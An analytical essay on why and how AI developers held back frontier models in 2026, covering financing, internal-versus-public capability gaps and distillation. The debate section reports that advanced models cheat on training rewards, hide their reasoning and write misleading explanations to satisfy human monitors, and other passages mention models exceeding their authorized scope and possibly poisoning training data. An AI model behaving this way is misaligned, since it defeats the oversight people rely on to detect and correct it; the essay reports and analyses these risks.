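If permanently withholding its best model cost Anthropic a fifth of its revenue, the same proportion as in that example, it would lose about $13.6 billion a year in sales at the third-quarter pace and save $2.6 billion in partner fees and marketing. With its existing operating loss, the shortfall would be around $13 billion a year, which the September cash would cover for about ten years. If withholding the model halved its revenue, the shortfall would be about $30 billion a year, and the cash would last more than four years.

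These figures assume that costs stay at their third-quarter level, which the new contracts rule out. They also assume that the loss stops at a fifth or a half. Customers who found a better model elsewhere might leave, and 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage-based charges, so many of them could cut their spending quickly. Five customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first half of the year. Even so, Anthropic could have afforded a delay of several months in 2026, and probably one of a year. It could not have honored its contracts if it had stopped selling for several years.

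### Who else could pay?

Investors have been willing to pay for research long before it produced sales. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation*, Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of $183 billion, or 37 times its annualized revenue of $5 billion. At its listing price in November 2026, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion including employees' stock options, or 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors paid more per dollar of revenue when revenue was lower because they expected it to grow. A developer that withholds a model asks investors to wait longer for sales, and they may agree if they believe the next model will earn far more.

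The supply of such money is large, but too small to sustain the recent growth for long. Heninger extrapolated the funding trends in 2025 and found that Anthropic would have received about $270 billion by July 2027. After its November share sales, eight months before that date, it had already raised around $246 billion. On the same trends, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together would have taken in more than 60 percent of all the money in US venture capital funds by July 2027. Anthropic avoided that limit by turning to cloud companies, lenders and the stock market. But if the trend continued, Anthropic would receive $12 trillion by 2030, about a fifth of the value of the whole US stock market in 2025. Heninger called his extrapolation reckless and concluded that developers would need substantial new wealth created by AI to keep such growth going.

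Suppliers have become some of the largest investors. Amazon has put about $18 billion into Anthropic and Google about $23 billion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) lists potential further financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. All three also sell Anthropic chips or computing time, so much of the money would return to them. Lenders finance some of the chips too. In the Big Sky deal, a company set up for the purpose borrowed $35 billion, bought chips and rented them to Anthropic, while Broadcom guaranteed most of the debt. Anthropic doesn't have to buy the chips upfront, but it must pay rent every month. Such financing suits a developer with steady sales much better than one that plans to sell nothing for years.

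These backers can profit without the developer making money. Amazon recorded a pretax gain of $9.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025 because its stake in Anthropic had become more valuable. In the same quarter, losses at OpenAI, in which Microsoft held 27 percent, reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. Microsoft could bear the loss because it had other profitable businesses.

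#### Google, Meta and DeepSeek

A developer inside a larger company doesn't need outside backers. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI group get most of their money from their parent companies, which don't publish the amounts. Google could withhold its best Gemini model and pay for DeepMind's research out of its advertising income. Meta can earn back the cost of a model it never sells if the model makes its advertising more effective. In both cases the return would appear in the company's accounts as advertising revenue, and outsiders couldn't tell how much of it came from AI.

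Google and Meta are best able to pay for the strong version of the scenario, in which a developer sells almost nothing, but their shareholders also expect a return. Even a very profitable company can need outside money at this scale. Meta was trying to raise as much as $95 billion in late October 2026.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, belongs to a hedge fund. A US congressional report estimated that DeepSeek had received $420 million from the fund by April 2025. That would pay for about two weeks of Anthropic's research compute at its rate of spending in the first half of 2026. Trading profits can support a developer with low costs, but a fund would have to be enormously successful to pay for research on Anthropic's scale.

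#### Governments

State investment funds already own shares in AI developers. Singapore's GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority invested in Anthropic's September 2025 funding round. These funds buy shares to earn a return, so they have the same interest in a developer's eventual sales as private investors do.

A government that wanted the resulting model for itself could also pay for the research directly, and the developer would then not need customers or shareholders. At Anthropic's first-half rate, the research compute would cost about $12 billion a year, or 0.04 percent of US output, which a rich country could easily afford. The government would probably want control in return. In February 2026 the Trump administration declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company set limits on military use of its models. Anthropic sued, and both sides are appealing court rulings. A developer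 that depended on government money would find it much harder to set such limits.

#### Developers without a product

Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, comes closest to keeping all its models for research. It set out to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligent AI, and it had raised about $3 billion by 2025. Investors will evidently fund research without a product, at least on that scale.

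A company like this needs no compute to serve customers, pays no fees to cloud companies that resell its model, and can do without a sales department, so it can spend nearly everything it raises on research. But $3 billion would pay for only three months of research compute at Anthropic's first-half rate. To match Anthropic, it would have to raise that much every quarter, with no revenue to show investors and possibly no public results. It could succeed with less money if it found a much cheaper method, but otherwise it will probably fall behind developers that have customers.

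### What changes when a developer lists its shares

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 in its initial public offering. They opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed at just over $97, 17 percent above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). At the closing price the company was worth about $1.3 trillion, not counting stock options. The offering totaled $81.3 billion, compared with $75 billion for SpaceX's in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*).

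A high share price makes research cheaper to finance. At $97 a share, Anthropic could raise another $103 billion, enough to cover its five largest compute contracts for a year, by issuing new shares worth about 8 percent of the company. Funding a year of research compute at the first-half rate would take less than 1 percent. If the price halved, Anthropic would have to issue twice as many shares. But the price reflects the sales investors expect. If Anthropic announced that it would stop selling its best models, its shares would likely fall just when it most needed to raise money.

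Outside shareholders can't force Anthropic to release a model. Under the November 17 amendment, the seven co-founders together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly and the interests of others it affects.

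Shareholders can still sell, which could lower the share price. A falling price would directly affect the researchers Anthropic needs to keep, because its employees also own shares, and most of them could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings from the first day. Lucas Wyland Walter, a software entrepreneur interviewed by Observer, calculates that spending 7 percent less on compute would have eliminated the operating loss for the first nine months of 2026. If research took two thirds of that compute, cutting research compute by about a tenth would have done the same. A company without public shareholders can more easily ignore the option of cutting research.

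However, Anthropic didn't promise its new shareholders that sales would come first. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan for "closing the loop", using AI to build better AI, which Anthropic would do to keep up with its rivals. Investors could at least read that plan before buying shares.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace both the training and the deployment of AI systems, and wrote, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." At the time, Anthropic had more money than ever before, and most of its compute bills had not yet arrived.

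## Which models have been held back, for how long and why?

By the time Anthropic listed its shares, its staff and OpenAI's were using models that customers couldn't buy. The table shows the best-documented cases, roughly in order of appearance. Developers rarely announce when staff first get a model, so where that date is unknown, the table gives the end of training or the earliest sign of internal use.

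| Model | First internal use | Release or latest known status | Stated reason | Internal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | After training ended in August 2022 | On sale from March 2023 | Safety testing | Programming, customer support, sales, content moderation |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Late February 2026 | Limited access from April 2026, no general release | Cybersecurity, cost | Coding and research |
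| Unnamed long-horizon model (OpenAI) | By May 2026 | Unreleased in July 2026 | Safety incidents | Mathematics, long research tasks |
| Model 2 (Anthropic) | By mid-July 2026 | Unreleased, no plans for release | Exploratory, not meant for customers | Coding, agents, data generation |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | By August 2026 | On sale from September 2026 | Cybersecurity | Product development |
| Model 3 (Anthropic) | Training ended August–September 2026 | Unreleased | Unknown | AI research |
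| Unnamed mathematics model (OpenAI) | By early September 2026 | Unreleased | Unknown | Mathematical proofs |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | By September 2026 | October release shelved | Didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope | Unknown |
| Model 4 (Anthropic) | Training ended September–October 2026 | Unreleased | Unknown | AI research |

These may be fewer than nine separate models, because companies use code names and train several versions of the same model.

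Delays of several months are not new. OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after training it, and used much of that time for safety testing. Anthropic had an unreleased model in 2022 as well. It appears under the name "Unreleased 2022" in a November 2026 study by METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Claude Mythos Preview became public in March 2026 through a leak of draft announcements. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), the drafts said Anthropic planned a slow release because it thought the model was far ahead of any other in cybersecurity and because the model was very expensive to run. On April 7 Anthropic published a risk assessment of the model, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). That month it gave access to about 50 companies and organizations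 that manage critical infrastructure, so that they could fix weaknesses in their software before attackers found them. When Anthropic wanted to include more organizations, the White House objected, according to Westword's *White House Wants to Vet Powerful AI Models for Risks*.

In June Anthropic put a related model, Claude Fable 5, on general sale. In *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (Hendrix, 2026), Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, explained that Fable and Mythos share a base model, but that Anthropic retrained Fable to refuse offensive hacking requests and added a separate filter. Customers got a model of this class about three and a half months after Anthropic's staff did.

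On June 12 the US Department of Commerce barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers to comply. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it restricted internal use too. Fable was back on sale by September.

OpenAI's long-horizon model, built to work on one task for a long time, made headlines in May for its mathematics. In July OpenAI disclosed that it had withdrawn the model from its own staff after safety incidents. It has since improved the safeguards and restored access, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon called it a good sign that the company had withdrawn "a well loved system" even though this reduced "internal acceleration", so the model was evidently already helping with research.

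OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra that summer because it couldn't rule out that the model was too capable in cybersecurity, as Xataka reported in August. OpenAI began selling Astra in September. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests.

Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in its August *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the period up to July 15. Staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, data generation and agentic work, in which a model carries out many steps by itself. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that Model 2 was noticeably better at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than that from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Explaining why it was holding Model 2 back, Anthropic told Axios that it regularly trains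 exploratory versions it never intends to sell. Xataka instead presents Model 2 as too powerful to release.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have released Models 2, 3 or 4 since. The Indian Express listed all three as unreleased in early November, and Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* described them as better than any model the public had seen. Customers might not recognize a later release, because the numbers are code names and Anthropic could sell a modified version under another name. Anthropic's plans can also change. In April it had no plans for a general release of Mythos Preview, and two months later it was selling Fable 5.

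### How large is the internal–public gap?

METR's study charts the scores of Anthropic's released and unreleased models on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Jacob Brinton estimated from this chart that the gap between the best internal model and the best one on sale averaged about 5 points from late February to late September.

In the spring, Anthropic drew a straight line through the scores of its best models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, while Opus 4.7, which went on sale later in April, scored 1.0 point above it. Between February, when Opus 4.6 came out, and April, the line rose by about 2.3 points. If Opus 4.6 was exactly on the line, Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher than Opus 4.6.

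For July, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 repeats scores that a commenter posted of 161.29 for Mythos 5 and 162.79 for Model 2 (*Anthropic自曝"私藏核武器"，Model 2比Mythos 5更强*, 2026). The last row below assumes that Fable 5 would score the same as Mythos 5.

| Period in 2026 | Best model inside Anthropic | Best model on sale | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late February to mid-April | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | 8 points |
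| Mid-April to early June | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 | 4.5 points |
| Mid-July | Model 2 | Fable 5 | 1.5 points |

The first two periods cover about 15 weeks and average a gap of about 6 points. For the full 30 weeks to average 5, the remaining 15 would have to average about 4. The July gap was smaller than that, so the gap probably widened again in August and September, when Anthropic was finishing Models 3 and 4. Counting Fable 5 as unavailable after the government's order would also raise the average. Either way, 5 points is the middle of a wide range, because the gap jumps when staff get a new model and shrinks when customers get it too.

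At 13.6 points a year, a 5-point gap equals 4.4 months of progress. But Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. If the earlier rate was about 13.6 points a year, the new one is about 26, and the same gap equals only 2.3 months. METR's margin of error for the faster rate gives a range of 1.6 to 2.9 months.

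The shorter figure is roughly how long Anthropic's researchers needed to gain 5 points, and the longer one may be closer to how long customers would have to wait. Mowshowitz notes that the scores of released models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change in pace. If the models on sale kept improving at the old rate, they would need more than four months to make up the difference.

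Both figures are shorter than GPT-4's seven-month delay. At a rate of 26 points a year, another delay that long would leave customers about 15 points behind, three times Brinton's average.

Users of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate that these models trailed the leading closed American ones by just over four months in September. If Anthropic's products were among the leaders, adding Brinton's gap would put its internal models roughly six to eight months ahead of the best open ones.

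These estimates are fragile. Brinton's number covers only Anthropic and comes from reading a chart, where an error of one point would change it by a fifth. Outsiders don't have the test results for unreleased models, so they can't recalculate those models' AECI scores. METR did see the results, but the public version of the study is missing most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it.

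The tests are becoming less useful. Anthropic reports that its most concrete task-based evaluations have saturated, meaning that models do so well on them that further improvement no longer shows. It didn't run the full set of tests on Model 2 because it had no plans to sell the model.

A single score can also hide the differences that matter most for research. Model 2 is better than Mythos 5 in some areas and worse in others. Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on CoBench, a test based on Anthropic's real research tasks, which was 8 percentage points more than Mythos Preview. Anthropic's human researchers score 85 percent. A company that trains a model mainly for its own work could improve it a lot on such tasks without raising its overall index score much.

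The index probably also understates the practical difference between staff and customers. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, makes a rough guess that AI companies run their models with 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users. A researcher who can run thousands of copies for a week can do more than a subscriber with the same model. Staff may also have versions without the refusals built into Fable.

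### Safety, cost and advantage

Developers cited two kinds of danger. With Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, they mainly worried about what customers might do with the model, such as attacking computer systems. With the long-horizon model and GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI worried about what the model itself might do. Keeping a model inside the company can reduce the danger from customers, but a model that exceeds its limits is also a danger to the company that built it, and to others if it gets out.

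Fear of misuse can even be an argument for a permanently large gap. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* considers a strategy in which developers release only models that don't advance the public frontier and give defenders the better ones, which would give defenders the largest possible head start. But the essay also argues that the worst misuse may come from technologies that future superintelligent systems invent. If so, how well society handles the whole transition matters more than whether it has fixed particular weaknesses, and people who can't use the latest models may be less prepared.

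The right delay may also depend on the type of danger. Biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but a developer can make a model refuse dangerous biology requests without hindering defenders. In cybersecurity, an engineer who wants to fix a weakness often has to ask the same questions as an attacker, so it is harder to sell a safe version of a model like Mythos than to filter a model for biology.

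Cost was a separate reason for holding back Mythos Preview. According to the leaked drafts, Anthropic was trying to make the model "much more efficient before any general release". If each answer needs three times as much computing power, the same chips can serve only a third as many requests, and the price per request has to triple to bring in the same revenue. Anthropic had too little compute for its existing customers in 2026. It didn't cite this shortage as a reason for holding Mythos back, but a general release would have made it worse.

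No developer in the table says it withheld a model to stay ahead of competitors. Thibault Sottiaux said that Astra had been a big competitive advantage for OpenAI before its release. His remark shows that the benefit existed, but not that OpenAI delayed Astra to get it.

Dario Amodei counts the delay of Mythos among the costly steps Anthropic has taken for safety. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts that Amodei also acknowledged people could suggest ulterior motives for each of these steps. The delay looks like a smaller sacrifice because Mythos is expensive to run, so Anthropic couldn't have served it to everyone cheaply anyway. Still, the danger was real enough that Anthropic limited access even though, by its own account, its safety policy didn't require it to.

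A single decision often serves both commercial and safety purposes. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the company had redacted METR's study because the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Publishing them could have both helped competitors and increased the risk, so we can't tell from the redactions alone which concern mattered more, and the same is true when a company withholds a model.

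Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that he believes many people in the industry are sincere in their views on safety. He also thinks commercial interests matter a lot, since the leading developers have little to protect them from cheaper rivals.

### The debate over internal-only models

Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe that their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*, reported this for Axios on November 24, based on more than two dozen sources who knew about the internal debates. The sources described unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale. People at the companies and elsewhere in AI research are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some want the companies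 to stop training new models.

Their doubts are largely about control. Developers train models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for passing tests. More capable models are better at earning these rewards by cheating. Developers also look for bad behavior by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. According to the sources, the most advanced internal models show less of this reasoning, and some have written misleading explanations that would satisfy a human monitor. OpenAI had already acknowledged a milder form of this problem with a model it released. Tom's Hardware reports that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

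An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow down releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said of the internal-only proposal, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility starts in training and includes its own use of its models. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for a recent model to improve security.

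Anthropic has a point. If researchers can't tell whether a model is deceiving them, letting it write the code for its successor could be more dangerous than letting customers use it for office work. An internal-only policy would protect the public from misuse by customers, but it wouldn't solve the control problem that worries these employees most.

Mills's sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter, but some of the evidence is public. One of Anthropic's mathematicians, with help from a research version of Claude that isn't on sale, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. These results suggest that unreleased models have a large lead in mathematics, which may not extend to other work. The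 claim that the models are "far more powerful" goes well beyond an average gap of 5 points. Both could be true, since Brinton's period ended in late September and Anthropic finished training Model 4 around that time or later.

Employees who knew what a release would involve told Mills they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety. They expected commercial pressure to make companies release models too early, whereas in the hoarding scenario the same pressure would lead companies to withhold them.

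### Does the reason change the economic effect?

Suppose two developers each keep a new model from customers for four months, one because it fears cyberattacks and the other because it wants to stay ahead. If both let their researchers use the model freely, each gives up the same revenue (about $3.3 billion in the earlier example), pays for the same chips and gets the same help with its next model. The difference in motive would not appear in the companies' accounts or in GDP.

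A developer gains less research progress from a model it holds back if it also restricts its own staff's access, as OpenAI did with the long-horizon model. If a model doubles the speed of research, staff who use it for four months make eight months' worth of progress. If they lose access for one of those months, they make seven months' worth. A developer that keeps a model from everyone, including its staff, until it is safe gives up revenue without speeding up its research, and its capability no longer grows ahead of its sales.

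The motive can also affect how long the delay lasts. A developer that worries about misuse can let outside organizations use the model while it works on safeguards, and can sell a restricted version as soon as they work, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A developer that wanted exclusive use would have little reason to do either, unless it needed the revenue or a competitor had caught up. But a delay that starts for safety reasons can continue because the company finds it useful, and its staff may disagree about the reason.

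If Anthropic adopted an internal-only policy and stopped improving the models it sells, a 5-point gap would widen to about 31 points within a year at METR's rate of progress. Some people in Mills's report favor a less drastic version, in which AI companies would keep their frontier models internal and give outsiders access through products for business, science, mathematics and other fields. Their revenue could keep growing even though nobody else could use the models directly.

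## How do held-back models improve the products that are sold?

A developer can earn money from a model that only its staff use if that model helps train a cheaper one for customers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), frontier developers routinely do this with their own models. The stronger model is called the teacher and the cheaper one the student. The developer can train the student to match the teacher's output probabilities, or train it on text, practice problems and grades that the teacher produced.

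### Copying the teacher's probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives each possible next token a score, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used a version of the formula with a temperature T:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of option i and qᵢ is its probability. Models normally run at a temperature of T = 1, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even.

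Suppose a teacher has to continue the sentence "The capital of Australia is", and gives Canberra a score of 10, Sydney 6 and Melbourne 4. If these are the only options, their probabilities at temperature T = 1 are 98.0, 1.8 and 0.2 percent. At T = 4 they are 63, 23 and 14 percent. An ordinary training text would give the student only the correct answer, Canberra. The teacher's probabilities also show that Sydney is a more natural mistake than Melbourne, and at the higher temperature the wrong answers are likely enough to affect the student's training. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) similarly explains that high probabilities for several image categories might mean that a picture lies close to the boundary between them.

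The developer runs both models on the same material at the same high temperature, then adjusts the student to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far off it is:

L = (1 − w) · T² · H(p, q) + w · H(y, q′)

H(p, q) is the cross-entropy, −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, which is smallest when the student's probabilities q equal the teacher's probabilities p. The second term compares the correct answer y with the student's probabilities at T = 1, written q′. The weight w sets how much the correct answer counts, and Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results when it counted considerably less than the teacher's probabilities. They included T² because the teacher's influence on each adjustment would otherwise shrink with the square of the temperature, to a sixteenth at T = 4. After training, the student runs at T = 1.

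The researchers tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, while a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made only 74. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the small network with ordinary training had none of the protections against overfitting that the large one had. In another trial, the researchers removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it still recognized 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" on images of other digits.

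Google already had a commercial use for the technique in 2015. Its researchers trained ten speech recognition models of a kind used in Android voice search, then trained one student model on their averaged predictions. The student kept more than 80 percent of the accuracy gained by using ten models instead of one to classify short stretches of sound, and running it took about a tenth of the computing power needed for all ten.

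### Training on the teacher's text

Copying probabilities requires access to the teacher's scores and is easiest when both models divide text into the same tokens. A simpler method is to have the teacher write answers and train the student to predict them one token at a time, like any other text. The student then gets only the token the teacher picked at each step. In the Australian example, "Sydney" would appear in about one of every 56 answers, so the student would need many answers to learn what one set of probabilities shows. But anyone who can send a model questions can use this method, including a competitor.

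In its January 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1, DeepSeek describes training six smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. One of them solved 72.6 percent of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics contest, compared with 47.0 percent when DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model directly through reinforcement learning. R1 was not a held-back model, however, because DeepSeek released it along with the smaller ones.

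### Problems, solutions and grades

A student model that only imitates its teacher's typical answers is unlikely to become better than the teacher. Synthetic data can get around this limit if the developer can tell good answers from bad ones.

For programming, the teacher could write a problem and a set of tests that any correct solution should pass. It then attempts the problem many times, a program runs the tests on each attempt, and the developer keeps the solutions that pass. If the teacher succeeds on 20 percent of its attempts, the chance of at least one correct solution in 16 independent attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97 percent. The developer can then train the student on correct solutions to nearly all such problems, even though the teacher fails on most attempts.

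The tests have to reject nearly all wrong solutions. If they accept 5 percent of the wrong solutions along with the correct ones, the developer keeps 20 correct solutions and 4 wrong ones from every 100 attempts, so a sixth of the training material is wrong. On harder problems, where the teacher succeeds only 2 percent of the time, the same tests would accept more than twice as many wrong solutions as correct ones.

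No program can check a legal memo or an essay this way, but a strong model can grade answers against a list of criteria or pick the better of two. The developer can then train the student on the highest-graded answers or use the grades as rewards. A held-back model may be especially useful as a grader, because a grade is a few tokens long and so costs much less to produce than a full answer. But the student also learns the grader's mistakes, such as a preference for long answers.

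The teacher can also build whole tasks for reinforcement learning. It might take a working program, insert a fault, and write the instructions and the scoring program. The student gets the broken program and a set of tools, and earns a reward if its repair passes. It doesn't need to see a solution by the teacher, so it can find methods the teacher wouldn't have used. It can also find ways to pass without repairing anything, so a person or another model has to look for these loopholes before the developer uses the task at scale.

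### When an expensive teacher pays for itself

Hinton and colleagues pointed out that training can use a huge amount of computation and doesn't have to happen in real time, while a model with many users has to answer quickly and cheaply. A model that is too slow and expensive to sell can therefore still be a good teacher for one that is sold.

In an example with invented numbers, a developer spends $1 billion to train a teacher that costs $40 per million tokens to run. The teacher generates a trillion tokens of training data for another $40 million. The student costs $3 per million tokens to run, and customers pay $10 per million tokens to use it. They would pay only $6 if the developer had trained the student without the teacher, so the teacher adds $4 to the revenue from every million tokens the student serves.

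| Tokens the student serves | Teacher's cost per million tokens served | Extra revenue | Gain or loss from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 trillion | $20.80 | $0.2 billion | −$0.84 billion |
| 260 trillion | $4.00 | $1.04 billion | $0 |
| 500 trillion | $2.08 | $2 billion | $0.96 billion |
| 2,000 trillion | $0.52 | $8 billion | $6.96 billion |

The developer could also sell access to the teacher to the few customers willing to pay more than $40 per million tokens. That makes sense if it has spare chips. Otherwise, the chips that produce a million tokens from the teacher could have produced about 13 million tokens from the student, worth $133, so the developer would have to charge more than $133 per million tokens to make selling the teacher worthwhile. A company as short of compute as Anthropic was in 2026 could therefore keep an expensive model off the market simply because it would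 earn more by using the same chips to run a student.

The result depends heavily on the $4. If competitors' cheap models improve just as quickly, customers won't pay extra for this one, and the developer needs the teacher only to keep up. A model already on sale might also produce nearly the same training data, and then the teacher would add much less than $4. But the developer doesn't have to recover the whole $1 billion from sales of the student if its researchers also use the teacher for their own work.

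### Did held-back models train the ones on sale?

The clearest example is Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025. Meta said it had distilled Maverick from Llama 4 Behemoth, a much larger model that it was still training and did not release. Behemoth used 288 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for each token, compared with Maverick's 17 billion, so running it took roughly 17 times as much computation. Meta said that during distillation it varied how much weight the loss gave to Behemoth's probabilities and to the correct answers, much like varying w in the formula above. Distillation didn't guarantee a strong product, and many users found Maverick disappointing.

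In an older and better-known story, Dylan Patel's firm SemiAnalysis claimed in December 2024 that Anthropic had finished Claude 3.5 Opus and, instead of selling it, had used it to generate training data and rewards for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic never confirmed this, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote the next month that no larger or more expensive model had been involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strategy would make business sense, but the story is not evidence that Anthropic followed it.

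Anthropic's 2026 documents come closer to showing the practice. The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the technical report that accompanied their launch, lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training material. Anthropic uses the same words for Claude Opus 4.7. It doesn't name the other models for any of these releases, and they could all have been older versions of Claude that were already on sale.

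Anthropic reported in April that its staff used an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, heavily to generate data, and in August it reported the same of another, Model 2. SiliconANGLE describes Model 2's output as AI training data. Some of this data probably went into products, since Anthropic would have had little reason to keep the best of it out. But Anthropic hasn't said which models trained on it, and the data could also have gone into experiments or other unreleased models.

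Judging by the dates, Mythos Preview is more likely to have contributed to Fable 5 than to Opus 4.7. Anthropic's staff had the model for only about seven weeks before Opus 4.7 went on sale, so it could probably have helped only with the last stages of Opus 4.7's training. They had it for more than three months before the release of Fable 5.

Low prices are weaker evidence of a held-back teacher model. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 perform nearly as well as more expensive flagship models, as well-distilled models would. But a developer can also achieve this with a more efficient design, cleaner data or longer reinforcement learning. Unless OpenAI or Anthropic describes how it trained them, these models don't prove that a held-back teacher exists.

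### Revenue without selling the best model

Distillation makes withholding a model much cheaper. In the earlier example, a four-month delay cost a developer $3.3 billion because the old model earned $10 million a year less per megawatt than the new one. If the developer instead sold a student trained by the new model, and the student earned only $2 million less, the delay would cost about $0.7 billion. The student also needs fewer chips for each answer, so it might earn more per megawatt than its teacher, in which case withholding the teacher would not reduce the developer's sales.

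A developer with good student models therefore doesn't need investors or a rich parent company to pay for years without revenue. Its sales can grow quickly while it keeps its best model for internal use, which makes the weak version of the scenario easier to sustain and the strong version harder to justify. Small sales would be surprising for a company that could distill a much better model, unless competition had pushed prices down.

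Customers would notice their product improving, but they couldn't tell how good its teacher model was. A student model might improve by 5 points on a capability index because its teacher was 6 points better, or because the teacher was 30 points better and the student was too small to learn the rest. Economic statistics would be even less informative, since quality gains may not show up in GDP when prices fall.

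Models trained with a held-back model's help can also spread its faults. In its risk assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered whether the model might poison the training data of future models. If a model writes or grades the training material for a product, customers are still partly exposed to it even when it stays inside the company. The Anthropic and OpenAI employees who want to keep the best models internal because they can't control them would also have to restrict the use of those models in training products.

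### Competitors as students

Once a model is on sale, competitors can train their own models on its outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to train smaller models on the outputs of its R1 model.

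Such a collection is cheap compared with training a frontier model, which can cost nearly $1 billion for a single run. If the average answer was 3,000 tokens long, 16 million answers would contain 48 billion tokens. They would cost $2.4 million even at $50 per million tokens, the later price of Fable's output. The copier still has to pay for its own computing and staff, but it avoids much of the work of finding out what good answers look like.

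The accounts concentrated on reasoning, coding and tool use, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the outlet that distillation lets competitors extract what a developer achieved through reinforcement learning. He called their gains "substantial", though Anthropic couldn't measure them precisely. He also said advanced chips still matter a great deal.

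In September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI extended the accusation to Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes distillation as the core of the six companies' development strategy and concludes that it significantly reduces their costs and development times. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), one of the agencies' examples is that Z.AI had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to improve its models' reasoning. The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost because it omits the cost of data obtained through distillation.

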